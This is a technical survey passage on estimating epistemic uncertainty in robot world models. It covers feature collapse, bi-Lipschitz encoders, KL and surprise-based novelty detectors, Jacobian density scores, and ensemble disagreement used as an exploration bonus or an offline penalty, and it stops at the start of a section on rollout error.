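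One experiment tested whether classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, were less certain about photographs of house numbers. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One classifier identified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498. Accuracy therefore does not reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same point with two networks that perform equally well on a toy problem.

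The usual remedy is to make distances between features $h(x)$ reflect distances between inputs $x$:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2.$$

The bi-Lipschitz condition sets lower and upper bounds on the distance between two inputs' features, in proportion to the distance between the inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower bound stops the network from merging distinct inputs. The upper bound limits how far a small change, such as camera noise, can move the features, so a slightly altered familiar image stays near other familiar images.

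Three methods from 2020 and 2021 try to enforce the condition:

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) adds a penalty that pulls the size of the network's gradient towards a fixed value. This is a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that training is sensitive to the penalty's weight.
- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.
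- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) uses the same constraints and then estimates the density of the training features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) treats low density as epistemic uncertainty because adding a point to the training data would raise the density there.

Residual connections work because part of the input passes through unchanged. If a block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$, and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, then by the triangle inequality

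$$(1 - c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le (1 + c)\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The factors multiply across blocks. With ten blocks and $c = 0.5$, the guarantee allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58, so two distinct inputs can still end up very close together.

Practical networks often lack even this guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalisation limit to 3 in DUE to preserve accuracy, but the argument above holds only for a limit below 1 on each residual branch. They also acknowledge that the layers that reduce image resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. Compression is a more basic problem for compact world models. LeWorldModel's encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into 192 numbers, so around any image there are at least 150,336 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the latent state unchanged to first order.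 The lower bound can therefore hold only on a restricted set of images, such as those that resemble the training data, and an unfamiliar observation may lie outside that set. V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state is larger than its input image, so comparing dimensions does not rule out the lower bound for that model.

The distance measure may also be wrong for the purpose. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation relies on Euclidean distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For example, if an oil patch darkens a 20-by-20-pixel area of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance from the original image is about 3.5. If the whole image dims by 0.05, the distance is about 19.4. An encoder that preserved these distances would place the dimmed image farther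 from the original than the image with the oil patch.

### Does the condition help?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. However, the two versions also used different networks, a VGG-19 without the constraint and a wide residual network with it. A wide residual network without the constraint scored 0.932 when they used the spread of its class probabilities as the uncertainty score, and an ensemble of five scored 0.967. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the change of network.

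*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested the parts separately. The bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. They improved the detection of unfamiliar images on some simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. Adding a reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse, as some features irrelevant to classification still vanished completely. Reconstruction may not prevent collapse in Dreamer either, although Dreamer's decoder has a much larger role in training than an extra term in a classifier's loss.

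*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two bounds into the network. A DUQ model with this design, trained on pictures of clothing, was better at detecting handwritten digits and printed letters. These are small greyscale images, very different from a robot's camera feed.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that the small Lipschitz constants these methods favour worsen collapse by concentrating the features around their mean. But this argument concerns absolute distances, and dividing every feature by ten also concentrates them without losing information. The condition is a reasonable aim for an encoder, but the evidence from classifiers doesn't justify relying on it in a planner.

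### Reconstruction error and Dreamer's two distributions

Another approach is to check the observation before the encoder's output replaces it. If Dreamer's encoder drops the oil, its decoder will reconstruct clean concrete, and subtracting the reconstruction from the camera image will reveal the patch. But the 20-by-20 patch covers 0.8% of the image and adds only 0.0008 to the average pixel error, and a slight blur elsewhere could easily add more. Reconstruction error also misses changes in behaviour when every frame looks ordinary, as well as unfamiliar objects that the decoder happens to reconstruct well.

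Dreamer offers a second signal, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its posterior and prior, which measures how much the new image changed the prediction from memory. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector on this signal for DreamerV2, the version before DreamerV3. Writing $Q$ for the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ and $h_0$ for an empty memory, the detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

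$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\Vert\, q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big).$$

The left side of the inequality is the error of the prediction from memory. The right side is how much closer the model gets to $Q$ with the image alone than with neither image nor memory. In familiar conditions memory predicts well, so the left side is small. After an unforeseen change, the left side tends to rise and the right side to fall. The threshold comes from the inequality itself, so nobody has to guess in advance how large a change will be.

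Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in ordinary simulated environments and then ran 300 episodes in each altered environment. They compared the KL score with a detector that decodes one image from the prior and one from the posterior and measures the difference between them. The table gives the AUROC for some of the changes and the average number of steps by which the KL detector's alarm was off.

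| Change to the environment | KL score | Difference between decoded images | Delay of KL alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | 0.01 or less |
| Walker: low friction | 0.961 | 0.943 | 17.3 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 0.787 | 0.281 | 9.9 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.708 | 0.605 | 52.6 |
| Walker: slight noise | 0.573 | 0.407 | 17.6 |
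| Quadruped: low damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 89.8 |
| Quadruped: high damping | 0.507 | 0.415 | 112.9 |

The KL detector's false-alarm rate in unaltered environments was at most 1%. An existing ensemble method averaged about 28% on the simulated robots and 31% on Atari games, although it was better at detecting some changes. All three methods were close to chance, or worse, at detecting changes to the quadruped's damping, plausibly because damping alters each step only slightly and the change shows up over many steps. The KL score also depends on the world model. On Freeway, a transformer-based model scored between 0.68 and 0.88 on changes where DreamerV2 scored above 0.98.

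The divergence also doesn't separate randomness in the environment from the model's lack of knowledge. If the prior gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 and the image then shows which face came up, the divergence is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for every roll. A loaded die gives the same value with the same prior, so a one-step score can't show that the odds have changed.

In one experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the detector flagged the back of a door that the agent had no reason to look at during training. They had defined novelty as contact with a fake goal, so they counted this as a mistake. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. For a planner, the original alarm was arguably right, because the model had no data about the back of the door.

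Both detectors in the table depend on the encoder. If the encoder gives the oily floor and the dry floor the same posterior, the two floors have the same KL score and decoded images. Only comparing the decoded image with the camera image could reveal the patch before the robot drives over it.

### Surprise in JEPA planners

The corresponding signal in a JEPA is surprise. Maes and colleagues tested it in three environments by teleporting objects or abruptly changing their colour. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly after teleportation in all three (p < 0.01), but the rise after colour changes was smaller and not significant. PLDM and DINO-WM responded to both changes in the two simpler environments. In the robot-arm environment, PLDM's response was weak and inconsistent, and DINO-WM did not respond significantly to either change.

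Low sensitivity to colour helps when the lighting changes, but it is dangerous when colour signals a hazard, such as a hotplate glowing red. The DINO-WM result is odd because small networks could predict the cube's position from DINO-WM's latent state almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. One possible explanation is that this latent state has about 200 times as many tokens as LeWorldModel's, and most of them describe a background that did not change, so the cube contributes little to the total distance. A significant difference in average surprise doesn't show how often a detector would catch a single event or raise a false alarm.

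Surprise also stays low for unfamiliar things that behave predictably. A glass standing still on a table looks the same in the next frame, so the predictor can get its embedding right without having learned anything about glass. Surprise rises when the glass breaks, just as it does with the oil once the robot is sliding.

### Density from the encoder's own geometry

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, found a way to estimate how typical an observation is without a decoder or a second observation. An encoder that spreads its embeddings evenly has to stretch crowded parts of the input space more than sparse ones. Suppose 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and the other 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2. To spread them evenly over an interval of length 1, the encoder must map the first part to a length of 0.9 and the second to a length of 0.1.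 Its slopes are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, which equal the densities of the data in the two parts.

The argument extends to JEPAs because a high-dimensional Gaussian, suitably scaled, is almost evenly spread over the surface of a sphere. In place of the slope, the method uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at $x$. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes in different directions, and the score is

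$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J(x)).$$

On synthetic data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. With pretrained image encoders, the score was much lower for pictures of galaxies, which were absent from pretraining, than for ordinary photographs.

The score depends on the observation itself, so two observations with the same latent state can get different scores. But the proof by Balestriero and colleagues fixes only a total over all the inputs that share an embedding. Within that group, the encoder can stretch more around some inputs than others, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the oily floor would score lower than the dry one.

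A score of this kind can also rate unfamiliar images as typical because they are simple. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by estimated density and found that several kinds of model gave the highest densities to smooth, uncluttered images. For the JEPA encoder I-JEPA, the rank correlation between estimated density and a compression-based measure of simplicity was 0.58. They also trained two other kinds of model on a single complicated image, and both still ranked simpler images as more probable. DINOv2 did not fit the pattern, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. With a correlation of 0.58, such a score may still be sensitive to novelty, but it could rate an unfamiliar blank wall or sheet of clear ice as typical.

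The score is also hard to use in practice. LeWorldModel's Jacobian would have 28.9 million entries for each image, and *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) reports that exact calculation often takes too much compute at realistic sizes. *LeCellModel* (2026), which applies the score to gene-expression data, treats it as a relative ranking because those data do not meet the theory's assumptions. A robot's engineers would likewise have to set any alarm threshold by experiment.

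### An imagined state has no observation

All four detectors need an observation, and an imagined rollout has none after its starting point. It has no camera image to compare with a reconstruction, no posterior to compare with the prior, no observed embedding for measuring surprise, and no input at which to compute a Jacobian. Decoding an imagined latent state into an image can't replace the missing observation, because the decoder generates that image from the prediction itself.

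These detectors can still stop a robot. If one of them flags the oil while the robot is two metres away on dry concrete, the robot can brake in time. They can't help it choose between plans, however. Let $C(a_{1:H})$ be the planning cost of an action sequence and $D(o_t)$ the detector's score for the current observation. For any weight $\lambda$,

$$\arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \big[\,C(a_{1:H}) + \lambda D(o_t)\,\big] = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} C(a_{1:H}),$$

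because the added term is the same for every plan. A route down a familiar aisle and a route through a door the robot has never opened get the same penalty. To make the planner prefer the aisle, the uncertainty term has to depend on the imagined latent states and actions, where any detail that the encoder dropped is already missing.

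## Measuring uncertainty with ensembles of latent predictors

An ensemble of latent predictors gives a planner an uncertainty estimate for each imagined latent state and action. The estimate can indicate where the training data barely constrain the next latent state.

### The standard procedure

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the encoder over the recorded data to obtain transitions $(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$.
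2. Freeze these latent states. If the encoder is still learning, detach them instead, so that the ensemble's prediction errors do not push the encoder towards representation collapse.
3. Train $K$ small networks to predict $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$. Each network starts from different random weights and usually receives the data in a different order.
4. For any latent state and action, real or imagined, compute the spread of the $K$ predictions.

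If network $k$ predicts $\mu_{k,j}$ for coordinate $j$, and $\bar\mu_j$ is the average over networks, a common measure is the variance over networks, averaged over the $d$ coordinates, as in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024):

$$D(z, a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_{k,j} - \bar\mu_j\big)^2.$$

Suppose five networks predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 for one coordinate. The variance is 0.00005. If they predict −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.215.

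During an imagined rollout, the world model's own predictor produces each latent state, and the ensemble only scores the uncertainty of each step. Designers keep the two separate partly because training $K$ complete world models would take about $K$ times as much compute as training one. Complete models would also have different latent spaces. In the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, for example, the best encoders can differ by a rotation or reflection. Two perfect models could then predict 1 and −1 for the same future, so their disagreement would be large even though both were correct.

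The drawback is that the ensemble does not measure the error of the predictor that the planner uses. If that predictor outputs $\hat z$ and the true next latent state is $z'$, then

$$\hat z - z' = (\hat z - \bar\mu) + (\bar\mu - z').$$

The ensemble's spread is evidence only about the second bracket. A large recurrent predictor may be inaccurate where five small networks agree, or accurate where they disagree. The planner has both predictions, so it could compute the first bracket at every imagined step, and a large gap would itself be a warning.

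### Avoiding uncertainty and seeking it

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used ensemble variance as a reward before anyone did so in Dreamer. Its agent has no task and receives a reward wherever its predictors disagree, which leads it to places where it has little data.

Uncertainty has the opposite use in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and can't test its plans. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward and justifies the penalty with a lower bound on the real return. It works with physical states, such as a simulated robot's joint angles and speeds.

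The argument starts from an exact identity. The model's error about a policy's total return equals a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path through the model. Each one-step error is the difference in value between the next state that the model predicts and the one that would really follow. Suppose rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size and the discount factor is $\gamma$, so that no value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the error in the predicted next-state distribution, then

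$$\text{real return} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

A policy's real return is therefore at least as high as its score on the right-hand side. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 cancels 99% of the maximum reward. The guarantee requires a true bound $u$, which nobody can compute for an unknown environment. Yu and colleagues use an estimate instead, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the practical algorithm, though it has the same form as the theorem.

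Each member of MOPO's ensemble predicts a mean and a spread, and the penalty uses the largest predicted spread rather than the disagreement between members. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this the "max aleatory" estimator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in "MOPO-style" methods as ensemble disagreement, which fits many later versions better than the original. A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined rollout once uncertainty crosses a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

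In the same month, *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) moved disagreement into a learned latent space. Its agent, Plan2Explore, uses a recurrent state-space model and trains five small networks alongside it. Each predicts the encoder's 1,024 features for the next image from the latent state and action. Sekar and colleagues also tried three versions that predicted parts of the latent state instead. Predicting the features worked best, possibly because the larger output gives the networks more parameters.

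Disagreement is the agent's only reward while it explores. A Dreamer actor learns in imagined rollouts to reach states where the five networks disagree, then acts in the environment. The new data improve both the world model and the ensemble. Afterwards, the experimenters supply a reward function for a task, and a second actor learns the task only from imagined rollouts.

Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, using 3.5 million environment steps and three random seeds. Plan2Explore scored 563.6 on average, compared with 694.8 for a Dreamer agent that received the task's reward throughout, 489.3 for an agent that sought high prediction error, and 342.1 for random exploration. Plan2Explore outscored the prediction-error agent on 12 of the 20 tasks, but about half of the difference in their averages came from one task, swinging up a pendulum,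 where Plan2Explore scored 793 and the prediction-error agent scored 57. When the task was to make a four-legged robot walk, Plan2Explore scored 183 and Dreamer scored 921.

Plan2Explore averaged 644 on eight tasks after a short period of task training, but 259 when it considered disagreement only one step ahead. Disagreement in imagined states therefore contained enough information to guide useful exploration.

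Later in 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues) used latent uncertainty as a penalty. Its method, LOMPO, builds the ensemble into the world model. All members share one encoder and one deterministic memory, but each has its own network for predicting the random part of the latent state. Training uses one randomly chosen member at each time step, which keeps compute close to that of a single model and places all members in the same latent space. Imagined rollouts also pick a random member at each step, so the ensemble's disagreement measures uncertainty in the same networks that generate the rollout. Disagreement can miss errors in the shared memory, however, because they affect every member in the same way.

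The table compares LOMPO with a similar latent-space agent that has no penalty and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Simulated task and dataset | LOMPO | Similar agent, no penalty | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, expert data | 75.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Turning a valve, early training data | 71.8 | 72.4 | 11.7 |
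| Flipping a pen, mixed data | 94.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| Opening a door, mixed data | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door, expert data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

Rafailov and colleagues also trained agents to close a desk drawer with a real robot arm, using 1,000 existing recordings. LOMPO pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 trials and closed it fully in 19. The agent without the penalty never succeeded. The penalty did not help in the setting shown in the last row of the table, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning dynamics from narrow expert data. An uncertainty penalty can discourage unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't add data about what those actions do.

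Plan2Explore and LOMPO use similar signals with opposite signs:

$$r_{\text{explore}} = +D(z, a), \qquad r_{\text{offline}} = r(z, a) - \lambda\, u(z, a).$$

In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues combine both uses in one formula. They train several predictors together with reward and value networks, then score a policy by $\bar G + w\,\sigma_G$, the mean of the predicted returns plus $w$ times their standard deviation. The score favours uncertain plans when $w$ is positive and penalises them when it is negative. Because the formula measures disagreement about returns, it excludes uncertainty that doesn't affect the task.

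The effect of an error in the uncertainty estimate depends on whether the estimate is added to the reward as a bonus or subtracted as a penalty. If Plan2Explore overestimates the uncertainty of a state, it visits the state and collects data that lower the disagreement. In LOMPO, the policy may learn to rely on a false prediction when uncertainty is underestimated, and no new data arrive to correct it. Good exploration results therefore don't show that the same estimate is reliable enough to use as a penalty.

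Recent work still uses uncertainty both as a penalty and as a guide for exploration. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises epistemic uncertainty in imagined transitions to train policies for real robots. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to guide a robot towards experiences that improve its vision model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses ensemble uncertainty to decide when a safety filter should intervene.

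### Other ways to compute the spread

Sekar and colleagues derive their measure from information gain, the amount that an observation is expected to reveal about the model's correct parameters. Information gain equals the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions, or total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. The members all have the same fixed variance, so the second term is constant and only the first varies. The combined prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, and its entropy has no convenient formula. They therefore use the variance of the members' means, which also grows as the predictions move apart.

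LOMPO's members predict variances as well as means. Its penalty draws a next latent state $z'$ from one member and measures how much the members differ in the log-probability they give it:

$$u = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log p_k(z')\big].$$

The variance of the members' log-probabilities at a single sample can be a noisy measure of their disagreement. For example, if two members predict Gaussians with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, their log-probabilities for a sample at 0 differ by 2, so the variance is 1 (dividing by the number of members). A sample at 1 is equally likely under both, so the variance is zero, although the members disagree just as much.

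Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which keeps the subtraction of entropies but replaces ordinary entropy with a version that has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures:

$$J = H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log \int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

The formula is exact because the integral of the product of two Gaussians is itself a Gaussian density. If member $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, then

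$$H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big) = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,k} \mathcal N\big(\mu_i;\, \mu_k,\, \Sigma_i + \Sigma_k\big)\Big].$$

For two one-dimensional members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart, this simplifies to

$$J = \log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

The divergence measures the gap between means relative to the noise the members predict. It is zero when the members are identical and, for members with equal spreads, never exceeds $\log K$. The next table compares it with the variance of the means, again dividing by 2.

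| Predictions of the two members | Variance of means | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 10 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Both means 0, standard deviations 1 and 100 | 0 | −0.95 |

The divergence $J$ has a practical advantage in latent spaces because it does not depend on their scale. Multiplying every latent state by the same number shifts both entropy terms equally, so $J$ does not change, but the variance of means does. LOMPO's penalty is also unaffected by this rescaling.

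The last row shows a weakness of $J$. $H_2$ depends mostly on where a distribution is concentrated, so one member with a narrow distribution can dominate the mixture and make $J$ negative. The effect builds up over coordinates. If two members have identical means in 100 coordinates but one predicts a 10% larger standard deviation in each, $J$ is about −3.4. Using ordinary entropy instead would keep $J$ from being negative, but $J$ would no longer have an exact formula. In a large latent space, engineers would need to check that differences in predicted spread don't hide differences between means.

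Evidential networks avoid an ensemble. In deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network outputs four numbers, $m, \nu, \alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe a distribution over possible means and variances:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal N(m, \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta).$$

For $\alpha > 1$, the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

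A planner needs only one run of the network for each state and action, and $\nu$ acts like a count of relevant examples. But the data don't determine that count, because the predicted distribution of an observation depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, the settings $\beta = 1, \nu = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4, \nu = 0.25$ fit any data equally well, so the choice between them depends on an extra penalty in training. The first gives 1 unit of aleatoric and 1 of epistemic uncertainty, and the second gives 0.4 and 1.6. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, review several analyses that similarly conclude that this penalty largely controls evidential estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The estimates are then meaningful only relative to one another.

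### Does disagreement include noise?

In the law of total variance, the variance of the ensemble members' mean predictions is exactly the epistemic term, not a mix of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as Seo and colleagues say. Sekar and colleagues argue that this variance falls to zero even in a random environment, because with enough data every member converges to the same average outcome.

The conflict is partly about what "variance of predictions" means. If each member returns a random sample from its predicted distribution, the samples differ even when the distributions are identical, so their variance includes noise. The variance of the members' predicted means does not include this noise.

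With limited data, however, noise affects the means too. Suppose each member estimates an average from its own $n$ examples, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the means across members is then about $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 examples, this is 0.01 if the noise has standard deviation 1, but rises to 1 if the standard deviation is 10. The larger value is still epistemic, because more data would reduce it. But it makes a noisy region look less familiar than a quiet one, even with the same amount of data about both. Members of a typical ensemble share their data, which weakens this effect, but they can still fit the same noise in different ways.

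The Jensen–Rényi divergence corrects for this. It is approximately the variance of the means divided by $2\sigma^2$ when the members have equal spreads and nearly equal means. In the example, this gives $1/(2n)$, or 0.005, for both regions. The divergence is therefore better for judging whether a region is familiar, provided the members predict the noise well. The variance of means is more useful for judging how far the average prediction may be from the truth, since a planner that must clear an obstacle by 5 centimetres needs an error estimate in units of distance.

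MOPO's original penalty includes noise because it consists of predicted spread. The agent would still incur the penalty on a slippery slope it had crossed a million times.

### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2025) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement can shrink as models grow, without any gain in knowledge. His proof concerns ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If single networks' predictions have variance $V$, the averages of $M$ independent networks have variance $V/M$. As $M$ grows, the disagreement between these averages goes to zero, even far from the training data.

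Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which he arranged in groupings ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became somewhat worse at detecting these photographs. He then proposed that a wide network similarly averages over its own parts, so that ensembles of wide networks behave like ensembles of ensembles.

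To test this, he trained ensembles of 10 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider. He measured disagreement with mutual information, the classifier's version of total minus aleatoric uncertainty. Accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%, while average disagreement fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing, which were absent from training.

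A planner with a fixed threshold of 0.15 would therefore have treated the average clothing picture differently just because the networks were larger. However, the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images improved slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.824 to 0.848. Disagreement on clothing was 5.7 times as high as on digits in the narrowest networks and 11 times as high in the widest. Kirsch notes that an earlier study of similar networks found a significant deterioration on CIFAR-10, so the improvement may not extend to harder images.

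Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement by selecting ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network. Their average disagreement about clothing was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. This result fits his explanation, but he acknowledges that it does not prove that internal averaging causes the decline.

All of these experiments use classifiers or a toy regression problem, so their relevance to latent predictors is indirect. Plan2Explore's networks have only two hidden layers, which may limit the effect. An ensemble of predictors as large as RoboJEPA's would be more susceptible to it.

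### Errors that all members share

Jiménez and colleagues, whose paper the machine-learning conference ICML accepted for 2026, make a more basic objection. A model's expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the difference between the average prediction of the trained models and the truth. It can come from limited data or from regularisation, which favours simple functions. An ensemble can measure only variance, so it misses any bias that its members share.

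The bias may also be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. If every member's mean is off by the same amount $b$ and each member learns a variance to match its errors, the learned variance is the average squared error, $\sigma^2 + b^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true noise variance. For example, if the world has no randomness and all members predict 0.3 too low, the ensemble's estimated aleatoric variance is 0.09 and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

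Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on a one-dimensional function that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and varies slowly with a lot of noise on the right. The ensemble smoothed over some of the oscillations. Where it did, its noise estimate was high, although the true noise was close to zero, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, although its predictions were clearly wrong. The researchers report the same problem on a real regression dataset and with other methods.

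They also argue that an ensemble misses part of the variance. Let $\mathcal D$ be the training dataset and $s$ the random choices made in training, such as initial weights. Then a prediction $\hat y$ varies by

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{s}(\hat y \mid \mathcal D)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\mathcal D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{s}[\hat y \mid \mathcal D]\big).$$

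Ensemble members that share a dataset vary only through $s$, so their variance leaves out the second term. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variance by drawing 20 datasets and training 10 networks on each. A normal ensemble of 10 networks gave a lower estimate. Training each member on a resampled version of one dataset did not fully close the gap, because resampling can't produce examples that the original dataset lacks.

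These results apply to latent predictors. A robot's predictor may smooth over the instant when its gripper touches an object, because contact changes the motion abruptly. If the training data include many contacts, ensemble members that learn their own variances can fit the resulting error as noise. Plan2Explore's members have a fixed variance, so the shared error shows up in neither their variance nor their disagreement, and the agent has no reason to collect more data about contact. MOPO penalises predicted spread, so its penalty can increase with the error, although it also increases with real noise. That may be a reason to penalise total uncertainty instead of the epistemic term alone when avoiding harm matters more than exploring efficiently.

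Predicted spread helps only where training data reveal the error. In the oil example, neither the predictors' disagreement nor their predicted noise would increase.

One answer to the objection is that an incomplete estimate can still be useful. Kirsch cites studies in which mutual information performed well against other measures, and Plan2Explore's results support using disagreement to choose what to explore. Jiménez and colleagues argue that success on a later task doesn't show whether an estimate separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, checking for bias on held-out data, and combining several methods.

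Another method trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on data outside its training set. The second model can detect shared bias because it learns from actual errors instead of disagreement between ensemble members, but it can be wrong too. For a latent planner, engineers could compare the ensemble's average prediction with the encoder's output on held-out recordings. A consistent difference in one direction would reveal shared bias. This test starts each prediction from a real observation, whereas in an imagined rollout the ensemble receives predicted latent states after the first step.

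## Why uncertainty can fall while a long imagined rollout goes wrong

After the first step of an imagined rollout, the ensemble scores a latent state that the model itself predicted, which may differ from the one the robot would actually reach. Let $z_k$ be the latent state that real observations would give after $k$ steps and $\hat z_k$ the imagined one. If $F$ is the true transition in latent space and $\hat F$ the learned one, then for the same actions

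$$\hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} = \underbrace{\hat F(\hat z_k, a_k) - F(\hat z_k, a_k)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{F(\hat z_k, a_k) - F(z_k, a_k)}_{\text{inherited error}}.$$

Ensemble disagreement is evidence only about the new error added at each step. The ensemble receives the imagined state $\hat z_k$ and never the real one $z_k$, so it can't detect error inherited from earlier steps. Suppose a plan would make a walking robot trip, but the imagined robot stays upright. The ensemble members may then agree on the next step, and predict it correctly for an upright robot, even though the real robot would be on the floor.

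In models that predict physical states, ensemble disagreement tends to grow with prediction error, because a wrong prediction usually leads to an unfamiliar state, where the ensemble members disagree more. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement also tracks accumulated error in Dreamer's latent space.

### Comparing imagined bodies with simulated ones

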